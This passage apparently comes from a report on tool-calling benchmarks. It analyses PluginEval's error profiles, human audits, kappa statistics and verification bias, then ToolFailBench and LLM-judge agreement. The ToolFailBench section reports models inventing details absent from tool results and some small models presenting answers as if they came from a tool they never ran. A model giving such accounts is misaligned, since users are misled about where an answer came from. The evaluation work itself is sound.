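| Qwen3-235B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 24.2% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 52.1% |

GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate of parameter errors but also the lowest accuracy. Its errors are in when it calls a tool and which tool it calls. It fails often on both positive and negative queries, so the simple remedies for calling tools too rarely or too often won't help it much.

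GPT-5.4's low parameter error rate may also mislead, because a query labelled as a missed call can't also count as a parameter error. Among the positive queries on which each model called all the required tools, 25.8% of GPT-5.4's had a parameter error, against 21.4% of Claude's and 21.1% of Gemini's. On this measure, GPT-5.4 ranks fourth of the five models, ahead of only Qwen3. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, since each model is judged on a different set of queries, but it gives no reason to think GPT-5.4 is especially good with parameters.

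The difference between Claude and Gemini looks more like a trade-off. Claude misses fewer necessary calls, and Gemini makes fewer unnecessary ones. Their overall accuracy is almost the same only because five sixths of the queries are positive. If half were negative, Gemini would score about 73% and Claude about 69%. They would tie if about 80% were positive, which is close to PluginEval's actual mix, so their order in the last column means very little.

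The table's spurious call rates also come from only about 500 negative queries, so a rate near 30% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. Gemini's lead over every other model except Qwen3 is well outside that range, but the gap between Claude's 29.1% and GPT-5.4's 33.2% could easily be due to chance.

Newer models have since succeeded all the models in these results. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Google's in October, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November. The table is still a useful example of what error profiles can reveal, but it is out of date for choosing a model.

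### Why dates cause so many parameter errors

Date and time errors are the largest group of parameter errors for every model. They affect 8.0% to 10.4% of positive queries and make up about half of all parameter errors.

Fixing date errors would help some models more than others. If Claude got every date right, it would complete at most 77.0% of positive queries, up from 67.6%, and fewer if some of those queries also contain other mistakes. GPT-5.4 would reach at most 57.2%, because missed calls cause about four times as many of its failures as date errors do.

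Dates are hard partly because users rarely write them in full. To turn "this Saturday" into "2026-12-12", a model needs the current date and has to count forward correctly. Some expressions are also ambiguous. On a Thursday, "next Saturday" can mean the Saturday two days away or the one nine days away, and a gold call usually records only one.

Benchmarks also differ on what counts as a correct date. According to *UniToolCall* (2026), ACEBench converts "tomorrow" into a calendar date, while HammerBench keeps the word. A model that follows one convention will fail under the other unless the judge has the date that "tomorrow" refers to. *UniToolCall* avoids the problem by excluding every tool whose schema mentions dates, times or durations. This makes the scores cleaner, but it removes the parameters that all five models in PluginEval handled worst.

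Some date errors may therefore be faults in the gold calls, like the unstated years that Agarwal and colleagues found in ConFETTI. A gold-anchored judge can't detect such faults, and it would penalize every model that made the same sensible guess. All models could have high rates of date errors because dates are hard or because some gold dates are arbitrary. Someone would have to read the failed queries to separate these causes.

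### A different difficulty mix

The original test contains 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard queries. Claude, the best model at every level, completes 93.9% of the easy positive queries, 65.3% of the medium ones and 10.8% of the hard ones. The five models complete between 2.8% and 10.8% of the hard ones.

With such large differences, the mix largely determines the score. Weighting Claude's three results by the original mix gives:

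0.4 × 93.9 + 0.4 × 65.3 + 0.2 × 10.8 = 65.8%

With 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard queries, the same results give:

0.6 × 93.9 + 0.3 × 65.3 + 0.1 × 10.8 = 77.0%

The model's score has risen by 11 points, although the model hasn't changed. When Xu and colleagues tested the models on this easier mix, every model's accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points.

| Model | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, easier mix | Spurious calls, original mix | Spurious calls, easier mix |
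|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.2% | 83.4% | 29.1% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 82.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.3% | 80.2% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.4% | 74.1% | 24.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.1% | 74.6% | 33.2% | 4.2% |

The order by accuracy barely changes, except that GPT-5.4 moves just ahead of Qwen3. But GPT-5.4's spurious call rate goes from the highest of the five to the lowest. A developer who saw only the original test would try to make GPT-5.4 more cautious, while one who saw only the easier test would leave it alone or encourage it to call tools more often.

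The new mix of difficulty levels can't by itself explain a change this large. Hard queries fall from 20% of the test to 10%, medium ones fall from 40% to 30%, and easy ones increase. No level loses more than half its share, so if each model's error rate at each level stayed the same, its overall rate couldn't fall by more than half. GPT-5.4's spurious call rate falls by 87%, from 33.2% to 4.2%, and the rates for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek fall by about 60%. Either the easier test uses different negative queries, or the difficulty of its negative queries doesn't follow the overall proportions.

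The models' ranking also changes with the benchmark. Xu and colleagues ran four of the models on three older tests, including NexusRaven. GPT-5.4 completed 49.2% of positive queries on PluginEval, 14 points behind DeepSeek, but 75.4% on NexusRaven, where DeepSeek completed 52.8%. An error profile depends on both the model and the queries, so a developer would do best to measure one on requests from their own users.

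### What three categories leave out

Calling the wrong tool on a positive query counts as a missed call, since the required tool is absent. This is consistent, but it combines two different failures. A model that answers from memory when it should have checked the weather needs to use tools more often, while one that calls `get_air_quality` by mistake would benefit more from clearer tool descriptions. Either failure could account for most of GPT-5.4's 33.7% missed-call rate, and the published rates don't show which.

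Other schemes separate these failures. Zhong and colleagues count calling a wrong function as one type of error and stopping before making all the required calls as another. In their early 2025 results, stopping early made up 21.0% of GPT-4o's errors and 19.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) also separates them, using fixed rules applied in order, with the check for a missing call first and the check for a wrong tool later. PluginEval already uses a program to compare tool names, so it could separate missing calls from wrong tools with almost no extra work.

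Extra calls on positive queries appear to have no category. For every model, the rates for correct queries, missed calls and parameter errors add up to 100%, apart from rounding. A positive query counts as correct if the model called all the required tools with the right arguments, and that definition doesn't exclude extra calls, such as the hotel search above. If the extra call booked a hotel, the user would surely consider the result a failure.

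The rate of spurious calls doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only negative queries. A model that rarely calls a tool when none is needed may still make extra calls when one is. *M^3-Bench* (2025) detects these extra calls by reporting precision as well as recall for individual calls. If a model makes both gold calls and an unnecessary hotel search, recall is 2/2, or 100%, but precision is 2/3, or 67%, because the hotel search matches no gold call. Adding precision to PluginEval's results would show how often its "correct" answers include unnecessary calls.

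### One model's idea of a hard negative

Xu and colleagues set the difficulty of the negative queries with a single reference router, a model that chooses which tool, if any, should handle a request. "Hard" therefore means hard for that router, and the same queries may not mislead other models.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) give some reason to worry about this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model from four language tests, and repeated this with 18 models. Filtering with stronger models left harder questions, and all the tested models scored lower on them. But the ranking of the tested models changed depending on which model did the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly.

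Phang and colleagues also found that filtering kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. The same could happen with negative queries. When a good router makes a call in response to one, the query may be deliberately misleading, or the call may be reasonable.

PluginEval's case is milder, because the router grades the negatives but doesn't by itself determine which ones the test contains. The models of 2021 were also far weaker than those that Xu and colleagues tested. Still, GPT-5.4's spurious call rate of 33.2% depends heavily on which negatives the test includes. Grading the queries with several routers from different developers, and having people check the queries that mislead most of the routers, would show how much of that rate depends on the choice of router.

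## PluginEval's human audit, and what it establishes

PluginEval's error rates depend on the accuracy of its gold calls and its judge, and Xu and colleagues had people check the two separately. Both checks are necessary because a judge that relies on the gold calls repeats any mistakes in them, and an audit of the judge alone would count the resulting verdicts as correct.

Three reviewers examined 300 items in each audit. The paper gives each reviewer's results by category, so readers can recompute the agreement figures.

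### The gold records

For the first audit, Xu and colleagues drew a random sample from the benchmark and kept its mix of 250 positive and 50 negative queries. For every query, the reviewers checked whether the gold record was right about the need for a tool. For positive queries, they also checked the choice of tool and the arguments.

| What the reviewers checked | Records | Reviewer 1 confirmed | Reviewer 2 confirmed | Reviewer 3 confirmed | Fleiss' kappa |
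|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a tool | 300 | 99.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 0.40 |
| Arguments | 250 | 98.0% | 96.4% | 97.6% | 0.69 |
| Whole record | 300 | 96.7% | 96.3% | 96.7% | 0.70 |

All three reviewers found the same errors in the choice of tool, in about 1% of positive queries.

The first row looks contradictory, since near-perfect confirmation comes with a kappa that Landis and Koch would call "fair". But the percentages correspond to very few rejections. Out of 900 verdicts on the need for a tool, Reviewer 1 rejected three records, Reviewer 3 rejected two and Reviewer 2 rejected none. Two verdicts drawn at random from this pool would almost always match:

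Pe = (895/900)² + (5/900)² ≈ 0.98895

The published kappa fits these totals only if both of Reviewer 3's rejections were among Reviewer 1's three. In that case the reviewers disagreed on three records. On each of those, one of the three possible pairs of reviewers still agreed, so:

Po = (297 + 3 × 1/3) / 300 ≈ 0.99333

kappa = (0.99333 − 0.98895) / (1 − 0.98895) ≈ 0.40

If Reviewer 3 had rejected two other records, kappa would be about zero, but the percentages in the table would be the same. Because Reviewer 2 rejected nothing, 0.40 is the highest kappa these totals allow.

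Xu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of negative labels. That is right if "negative" means a rejected record. It can't mean a query that needs no tool, because those make up a sixth of the sample. If reviewers had chosen between "needs a tool" and "needs no tool" and disagreed on only three queries, kappa would be about 0.98. Rare labels can lower kappa even more than they do here. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.067 between human experts who agreed 92.6% of the time.

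The low kappa is therefore no reason to distrust the gold records on this point. The rejection rate of 0% to 1% is the relevant figure for estimating how many records are wrong. But it is little evidence of whether the reviewers would notice a wrong record, because they saw hardly any. Adding deliberately corrupted records to the sample would have tested that.

The rejection rates for arguments are a little higher, at 2.0% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a parameter error on 18.5% of positive queries. If it failed every query with wrong gold arguments, those queries would account for between 11% and 20% of its parameter errors, depending on which reviewer is right. The actual share is probably smaller, because Claude will sometimes make the same mistake as the gold call or miss the call. Still, even when 97% of a benchmark's arguments are valid, a noticeable part of a good model's remaining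 errors can come from mistakes in the benchmark.

Even so, PluginEval's gold records look good by the field's standards. Agarwal and colleagues had to correct 14% of the gold labels in ConFETTI, while no PluginEval reviewer rejected more than 4% of whole records.

### The judge's labels

For the second audit, Xu and colleagues took a separate sample of 300 labels from the judge, GPT-5.2, with fixed numbers of each label. The reviewers checked whether each one matched the gold outcome.

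| Judge's label | Items | Reviewer 1 confirmed | Reviewer 2 confirmed | Reviewer 3 confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| Missed call | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Spurious call | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Parameter error | 100 | 93 | 92 | 88 |
| Total | 300 | 288 | 291 | 283 |
| Raw agreement | | 96.0% | 97.0% | 94.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | | 0.9451 | 0.9585 | 0.9221 |

The Fleiss' kappa among the reviewers was 0.9451, so on these figures the judge agrees with the reviewers about as well as they agree with each other.

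A third of the items required no judgement about meaning, because PluginEval identifies missed and spurious calls from tool names alone. The reviewers checked these items against the same gold outcome, so they could disagree only if the name comparison had gone wrong. Their 100% confirmation is useful evidence that this part of the system works. It provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-5.2 correctly treats "Shanghai City" and "Shanghai" as the same place, and Friday and Saturday as different days.

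The judge's reading of meaning affects the other 200 items, which it had labelled "correct" or "parameter error". All the disagreements are among them. To recompute kappa on these items, one needs to know which label the reviewers would have given instead, and the paper doesn't report this. Suppose that every disagreement swaps one of these two labels for the other. Reviewer 1's results would then be:

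| | Judge: correct | Judge: parameter error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1: correct** | 95 | 7 | 102 |
| **Reviewer 1: parameter error** | 5 | 93 | 98 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The judge used each label for half the items, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.49, which is exactly 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the reviewer's totals were different, because the reviewer's two shares always add up to 1. The formula for kappa then becomes very simple:

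kappa = (Po − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2Po − 1

| | Confirmed | Po | Kappa on the 200 items | Published kappa on all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 188 of 200 | 0.940 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Reviewer 2 | 191 of 200 | 0.955 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Reviewer 3 | 183 of 200 | 0.915 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

These values are still high, but each reviewer's distance from perfect agreement has roughly doubled. For Reviewer 1, it rose from 0.05 to 0.12.

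We can test the assumption that every disagreement was a swap against the published kappas. If it were true, the kappas on all 300 items would be 0.9446, 0.9585 and 0.9215 for Reviewers 1, 2 and 3. The figure for Reviewer 2 matches the published one exactly, but the other two are slightly too low, so Reviewers 1 and 3 probably gave some of the disputed items another label, such as "missed call". This hardly affects the result, since the kappas on the 200 items would be 0.89, 0.91 and 0.84 even if none of the disagreements were swaps.

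Some researchers use this formula on purpose. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes 2Po − 1 as a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and for differences between the raters' totals. In its example, balancing the two labels raised kappa from 0.18 to 0.77 without changing the number of agreements.

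PluginEval's audit sample is balanced in this way, which raises kappa. The judge marked 79% of Claude's full results in these two categories as correct. If its labels were right as often there as Reviewer 1 found them to be in the sample, Reviewer 1's kappa would be 0.85. In the easier version of the test, the judge marked 90% as correct, and kappa would fall to 0.76 under the same assumption, although the judge would be no worse at assessing any given call.

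Kappa also adds no information to an audit with two equally common labels. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasive tactics in messages written by language models, calculates kappa by reversing each machine label that an annotator had marked as wrong. For one category, accuracies of 94% and 98% give kappas of 0.88 and 0.96. These are again 2Po − 1, so they restate the accuracies on a different scale and are not separate evidence.

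### How many errors the judge overlooked

Xu and colleagues selected items by the judge's label, so the audit directly measures only how often the judge is right when it reports a parameter error. The reviewers' figures are 93%, 92% and 88%.

A developer also needs to know how many parameter errors the judge overlooked. In the same table, the judge caught 93 of the 98 parameter errors that Reviewer 1 found among the 200 items, but this 95% rate probably overstates how many it caught in the full results. The sample contains equal numbers of "correct" and "parameter error" labels, while the full results contain far more "correct" labels. The sample therefore underrepresents overlooked errors, which are all among the calls that the judge passed.

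Claude's results show how much difference this makes. The judge labelled about 1,690 of Claude's 2,500 positive queries as correct and 461 as parameter errors. Xu and colleagues don't break the audit down by tested model, so this calculation depends on the judge being as accurate on Claude's calls as on the whole sample.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: parameter error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's positive queries | 1,690 | 461 |
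| Actual parameter errors, at Reviewer 1's rates | 5%, or about 85 | 93%, or about 429 |

After this reweighting, the judge caught 429 of about 514 parameter errors, or roughly 84% instead of 95%. Reviewer 3's verdicts give 83% and Reviewer 2's give 96%.

The weighting also changes whether the judge looks too strict or too lenient. In the audit sample it looks slightly too strict, since Reviewer 1 overturned seven "parameter error" labels and five "correct" ones. At the same rates, the judge would look too lenient on Claude's full results, rejecting about 32 good calls and passing about 85 bad ones. The counts could also help correct Claude's measured error rate.

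Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give the example of a program that searches 1,100 patients' records for a disease. It flags 100 patients, and reviewers check 50 of these and 50 of the other 1,000. They confirm 49 of the flagged cases and find 3 that the program missed, so it appears to have caught 49 of 52 cases, or 94%. But each unflagged record in the sample represents 20 patients. Scaling up both samples gives 98 cases caught and 60 missed, so the program found only 62% of cases.

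*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, states the general rule that what a validation sample can estimate depends on whether researchers drew it by true label, by assigned label or at random. PluginEval's first audit used a random sample with the same mix as the benchmark, so its percentages apply to the whole benchmark without adjustment. The second audit's overall agreement of 94% to 97% applies only to labels in the proportions that Xu and colleagues chose.

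Reweighting can't make up for a small number of observations. Reviewer 1 found five overlooked errors in 100 items, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. For Claude's results, this means the judge could have caught anywhere from 69% to 92% of the parameter errors. The estimate also depends on the reviewer, since Reviewer 2 found only one error while the other two found five each. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, describes the same problem in medicine, where corrections become unreliable if the sample contains few overlooked cases.

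PluginEval's audit does at least include calls that the judge passed. Many audits check only the items that a model has flagged, and can miss a serious fault as a result. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied a language model that labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, but its false positive rate was below 1%, so a check of only the flagged advertisements would have found very few errors.

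The jobs the model missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught, because it tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long advertisement, and long advertisements are more often for better-paid jobs. A judge of tool calls might similarly overlook a wrong value in a call with many arguments. Models that write longer calls would then get better scores than they deserve. An audit that combines results from all the tested models can't detect this, and 100 "correct" labels are too few to divide among five models.

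### Confirming a label and choosing one

Reviewers who verify a label see it before they judge it, which can influence them when they are unsure. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. In blind labelling, reviewers read the model's call and the gold call and choose a label without seeing one first.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) used both methods with the same classifier. Nine models answered questions in a structured format, and a rule-based program sorted the outputs that broke the format's rules. Verma then labelled samples of these failures by hand. In the first round, of 144 failures, Verma could see the program's label. For the second round, of 100 failures, Verma chose and recorded the sample and procedure in advance, and hid the program's label.

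Agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The results by category are more revealing.

| Program's label | Agreement, label shown | Agreement, label hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Output wrapped in formatting marks | 25 of 25 | 34 of 40 |
| Identifier breaks the required pattern | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Text breaks a length limit | 30 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Three rarer categories | 58 of 59 | Not tested |
| All | 140 of 144 | 69 of 100 |

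The rarer categories don't explain the drop, since agreement in the first round was still 96% without them. Agreement fell most on the length labels. Few people can tell by eye whether a paragraph has 390 characters or 410. Verma agreed every time when the length label was shown, but often couldn't confirm that a text was too long when it was hidden.

The program's real accuracy is higher than the 69% measured in the blind round, because the human labels were less accurate than the program's. When Verma checked the 31 disagreements against the error records, the program had followed its definitions in every case. In 18 of them, it had correctly reported a length violation that Verma couldn't confirm from the displayed output. Most of the others involved either outputs that broke two rules at once or identifiers that Verma had put in another category. The blind round also showed that the earlier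 30 out of 30 was hardly an independent check, because the person confirming the labels couldn't verify them by reading.

The two rounds also differed in that Verma consulted an AI assistant only in the first, and used that round to improve the program. Verma did all the labelling alone and had also written the program. Verma could still reject a label after seeing it. During the first round, Verma noticed that an earlier version of the program had mislabelled outputs that merely copied the schema, and fixed the problem.

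A larger experiment isolates the effect of seeing a label. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 annotators to mark themes in quotations from community discussions, showing GPT-4's suggestions to only some of them. The annotators' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they worked unaided and by 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. GPT-4's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when it was graded against the assisted labels instead of the unaided ones, although its answers were the same. Assisted annotators also agreed more with each other. All five chose the same labels in 8% of cases when unaided and in 38% when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices.

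This last result affects how to read the kappa of 0.9451 among PluginEval's reviewers. Agreement between people is a good standard for a judge only if they answered independently. Three reviewers who all see the judge's label may agree partly because of that label. The effect also exists in much less subjective work, such as marking the grammatical class of words. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites a 1993 project in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they reviewed a program's output.

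PluginEval's audit is probably closer to the grammar project than to Schroeder's experiment. The reviewers had a gold call to compare with, and whether two dates match is rarely a matter of opinion. Hiding the label would presumably not change their judgments of missed and spurious calls. The label is more likely to sway them on parameter errors that take some effort to verify, such as an error in a call with eight arguments or in a date that depends on what day the user was writing.

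A blind audit is practical. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), a judge decided whether a model-written message was a genuine reply to the conversation and assigned it one of eight labels. Annotators checked the judge's work without seeing its labels or reasons, on one sample of hard cases and one with the natural mix of cases. The judge agreed with them on 90.5% of the yes-or-no decisions (kappa 0.73) but on only 58.5% of the full labels. The paper therefore relies on the judge for the yes-or-no question but doesn't treat it as equivalent to a human for assigning labels.

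Reviewers can still see the judge's label after choosing their own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels the characteristics of speakers in text, annotators recorded their decisions before seeing the model's output. Comparing the two also helped find human mistakes. Annotators who had worked through more than 10,000 items were usually right when they applied a label, but they often missed about half the cases where it belonged, and the model had caught some of these.

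Anchoring would distort the audit most on PluginEval's 100 "correct" labels. A reviewer can check a "parameter error" label by looking for the mistake, but to overturn a "correct" label they have to notice an error that the judge missed, when the label suggests there is none. Claude's results contain so many "correct" labels that each additional error found in the audited 100 would add about 17 to the estimated number that the judge missed. If Reviewer 1 had found ten errors among the 100 labels instead of five, the estimated share of Claude's parameter errors that the judge caught would fall from 84% to 72%.

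## ToolFailBench: skipped calls, unnecessary calls and ignored results

PluginEval evaluates only the call, not what the model does with the result. A model may look up a share price correctly and still give the user a price from its training data. Soni built ToolFailBench, released in July 2026, to detect this failure as well as skipped and unnecessary calls.

### Tools that contradict what the model remembers

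The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks need a tool and 50 are controls that need none. The tools are stand-ins that return prepared results. For the 750 tasks that need a tool, the result differs from the value a model probably remembers. For example, a share-price tool returns $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180, so a model that answers $180 hasn't used the result. If the tool returned the real price, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a correct answer came from the tool or from memory.

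The model can call one of the field's nine tools. If it does, the program returns the prepared result, and the model must answer without further calls. Each response receives one label, and four of the labels describe failures in using tools.

| Label | What the model does | Example | Verdict from comparing calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed call | Makes no valid call on a task that needs one | Answers "$180" from memory | Missed call |
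| Ignored result | Calls the tool but doesn't use what it returned | Calls `get_quote`, receives $247.83, answers "$180" | Correct |
| Fabricated output | Calls the tool but adds invented details | Answers "$247.83, with an average analyst target of $290", though the tool returned no target | Correct |
| Spurious call | Calls a tool on a control task | Calls `get_quote` when asked what a price-earnings ratio is | Spurious call |

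A model can make a perfect call and then ignore the result or fabricate an output, so comparing calls reveals neither error. Reading only the answer can also mislead. Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking made no working calls, but some of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by a plausible value, as if the model had looked it up.

Soni instructs the models to treat the tool's result as the "ground truth" and allows them to question an odd value only after reporting it. The label is therefore fair even when a model fails to report a price because it is 38% above the one it remembers. But the results don't show how far a model would trust its tools without such an instruction.

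### Similar scores, different failures

Soni ranks 19 models by the share of the 750 tasks on which each model called the right tool and used its result faithfully. These six show the range of scores.

| Model | Clean use | Missed call | Ignored result | Fabricated output | Spurious call, controls | Correct, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 97.2% |
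| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.0% |

Grok-4.3 has the highest score, but its lead over the next model, which scored 84.1%, could be due to chance. Most of Grok-4.3's failures are missed calls. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same score, but GPT-5.4-Mini ignores results eight times as often and misses fewer calls.

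As with PluginEval's parameter errors, the rate of ignored results looks lower when the total includes missed calls. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result on 30.4% of all tasks that needed a tool, but on 38% of those where it didn't miss the call.

The largest difference is on the controls. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about the same size and received the same questions and instructions, but Qwen answered 98.0% of the controls correctly and Llama 8.9%. Llama called a tool on more than three quarters of the controls. Size alone therefore doesn't explain whether a model avoids unnecessary tool calls.

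Soni describes the Llama models as always calling tools, yet they also have high rates of missed calls. This is because the two language models that judge the responses treat a call as missed if it went to the wrong tool, or if the model wrote it as ordinary text and the system never ran it. Llama-3.1-8B calls a tool on 98% of controls, so it probably tries to call one on nearly every other task too. Many of its missed calls are likely to be wrong or malformed calls, which an instruction to use tools more often wouldn't fix.

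The other 17 models made spurious calls on at most 1.6% of controls. In PluginEval, whose negative queries often look as if they need a tool, the rates were 19% to 33%. ToolFailBench's finance instructions list the kinds of question that need no tool, such as "Explain X", and its finance controls are questions of this kind. The low rates show that most models can follow a clear rule in easy cases, but the controls are too easy to show how those models would rank on harder ones.

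### Two judges and a rule classifier

Three automatic raters label each trace. The first is a program that looks for an executed call, checks whether the expected value appears in the answer, and searches for invented details. It can mistake a change of format for a failure, for example if the tool returns "347 minutes" and the model writes "5h 47m".

The other two are LLM judges, which have instructions to accept such differences. Both receive the same definitions and the same information about the task, but their prompts tell them to work differently. Qwen3.5-397B follows a decision tree. On a task that needs a tool, it asks in this order:

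1. Did the model call the expected tool? If not, the label is missed call.
2. Does the answer contain details that the tool didn't return? If so, it is fabricated output.
3. Does the answer reflect the returned values? If not, it is ignored result. Otherwise, the response is correct.

GLM-4.7 collects evidence from the trace, such as values in the answer that match or contradict the result, before it chooses a label. This difference between the judges might expose a mistake that both would make because of one prompt's wording.

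The final label is whichever one at least two of the three raters chose. If all three disagree, as happened in 1.5% of cases, the program's label is used. The three-way Fleiss' kappa is 0.69. In pairs, the two judges agree with each other more (0.77) than either does with the program (0.65 and 0.66).

The judges jointly overruled the program on 8.4% of labels, or about 1,590 of 18,900. This raised the average rate of clean tool use from 71% to 75%, a net gain of only about 570 clean responses. The other changes must have cancelled each other out, swapped one failure label for another, or affected the controls.

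Some of these changes may come from different definitions rather than misreading. The program assigns a missed call when it finds no executed call at all, while the judges check for a call to the expected tool. If a model calls the wrong tool, the program would probably find a value missing and report an ignored result. Both judges would report a missed call and outvote the program.

Eight of the 19 models belong to the Qwen family, so Soni checked whether the Qwen judge favoured them. Its clean-use rates were lower than the GLM judge's by 6.0 points for Qwen models and 6.2 points for the others. Favouritism would have made the gap for Qwen models noticeably smaller, so the check is reassuring. But it doesn't rule out a preference that both judges share, or show whether the GLM judge favours the one GLM model in the ranking.

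The judges also differ by about six points in this check, which is as large as the gap between second and tenth place in the ranking. Each judge used its own prompt, so the difference could come from the model or the prompt. Running both judges with both prompts would separate these effects.

Agreement also varies by field, with a kappa of 0.78 in real estate but only 0.51 in finance. Finance has the highest rate of ignored results, with a median of 12% among the 17 models other than Llama, compared with less than 1% in cybersecurity. The 12% figure comes from the rule-based program alone, and models often round or reformat large sums of money, so some of these cases may be faithful answers that the program misclassified.

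Soni's explanation for the kappa of 0.23 on unnecessary calls, the rarity of the label, makes sense within most models but not across all of them. The two Llama models made about 440 spurious calls, so such calls occur on about 9.5% of all control traces. With the label that common, the raters' 95% raw agreement would give:

Pe = 0.905² + 0.095² ≈ 0.828

kappa = (0.95 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.71

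The published kappa of 0.23 is therefore probably an average of separate kappas for each model. Twelve of the 19 models have no spurious calls in the final labels, so their kappas will be close to zero however well the raters work. The Llama traces would be a much better test of whether the raters can recognise a spurious call.

### Agreement among machines

Soni reports no human labels and acknowledges that the judges may share blind spots. A kappa of 0.69 shows that the three raters apply the scheme similarly, but not how often they are right. If all three accept an invented detail, they agree perfectly and the benchmark records a correct response.

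Taking a majority vote helps only as far as the raters make different mistakes. Suppose each rater labels 90% of traces correctly as clean or not clean. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be right on 97.2% of traces:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

But if the two judges always make the same mistakes, they outvote the program whenever it disagrees with them, and the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

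Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

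The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem, since the two with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking one judge several times doesn't help much either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that going from one vote to five raised a small judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

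The judges in ToolFailBench may have less correlated errors, because they can compare an answer with a known value, while people often disagree about Kohli's sentences. The rule-based program probably also makes different mistakes than a language model does. But it has only one vote, so it can't correct an error that both judges make.

Two judges may agree more with each other than with people. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of honest research, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.94 between them. On a sample of about 1,000 responses, their kappas with the majority label of three human annotators were 0.86 and 0.87. These are still high, but the judges disagreed with the human label on about 9% of the sample, while a reader who saw only the first kappa would expect about 4%.

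The gap can be much wider when the task calls for expert judgement. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three models and three senior law students rated legal analyses. The models' ratings were consistent with one another but agreed only weakly with the students' ratings.

Tool-calling benchmarks have this problem too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had three experts review 496 traces from four benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 traces (18.5%). The disagreement rate was 30.5% for LiveMCPBench, which uses an LLM judge, and 20.0% for the Berkeley benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* attributes a 20% figure to the Berkeley benchmark's LLM judge, but the Berkeley evaluator in this audit used rules rather than an LLM to compare calls and simulated states.

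In one case, a user wanted to return two orders, and the model transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The benchmark counted this as a pass because the database was unchanged, which was the expected state. These rates don't apply to ToolFailBench, which has simpler tasks, but they show that neither rules nor LLM judges are reliable enough to use without checking them.

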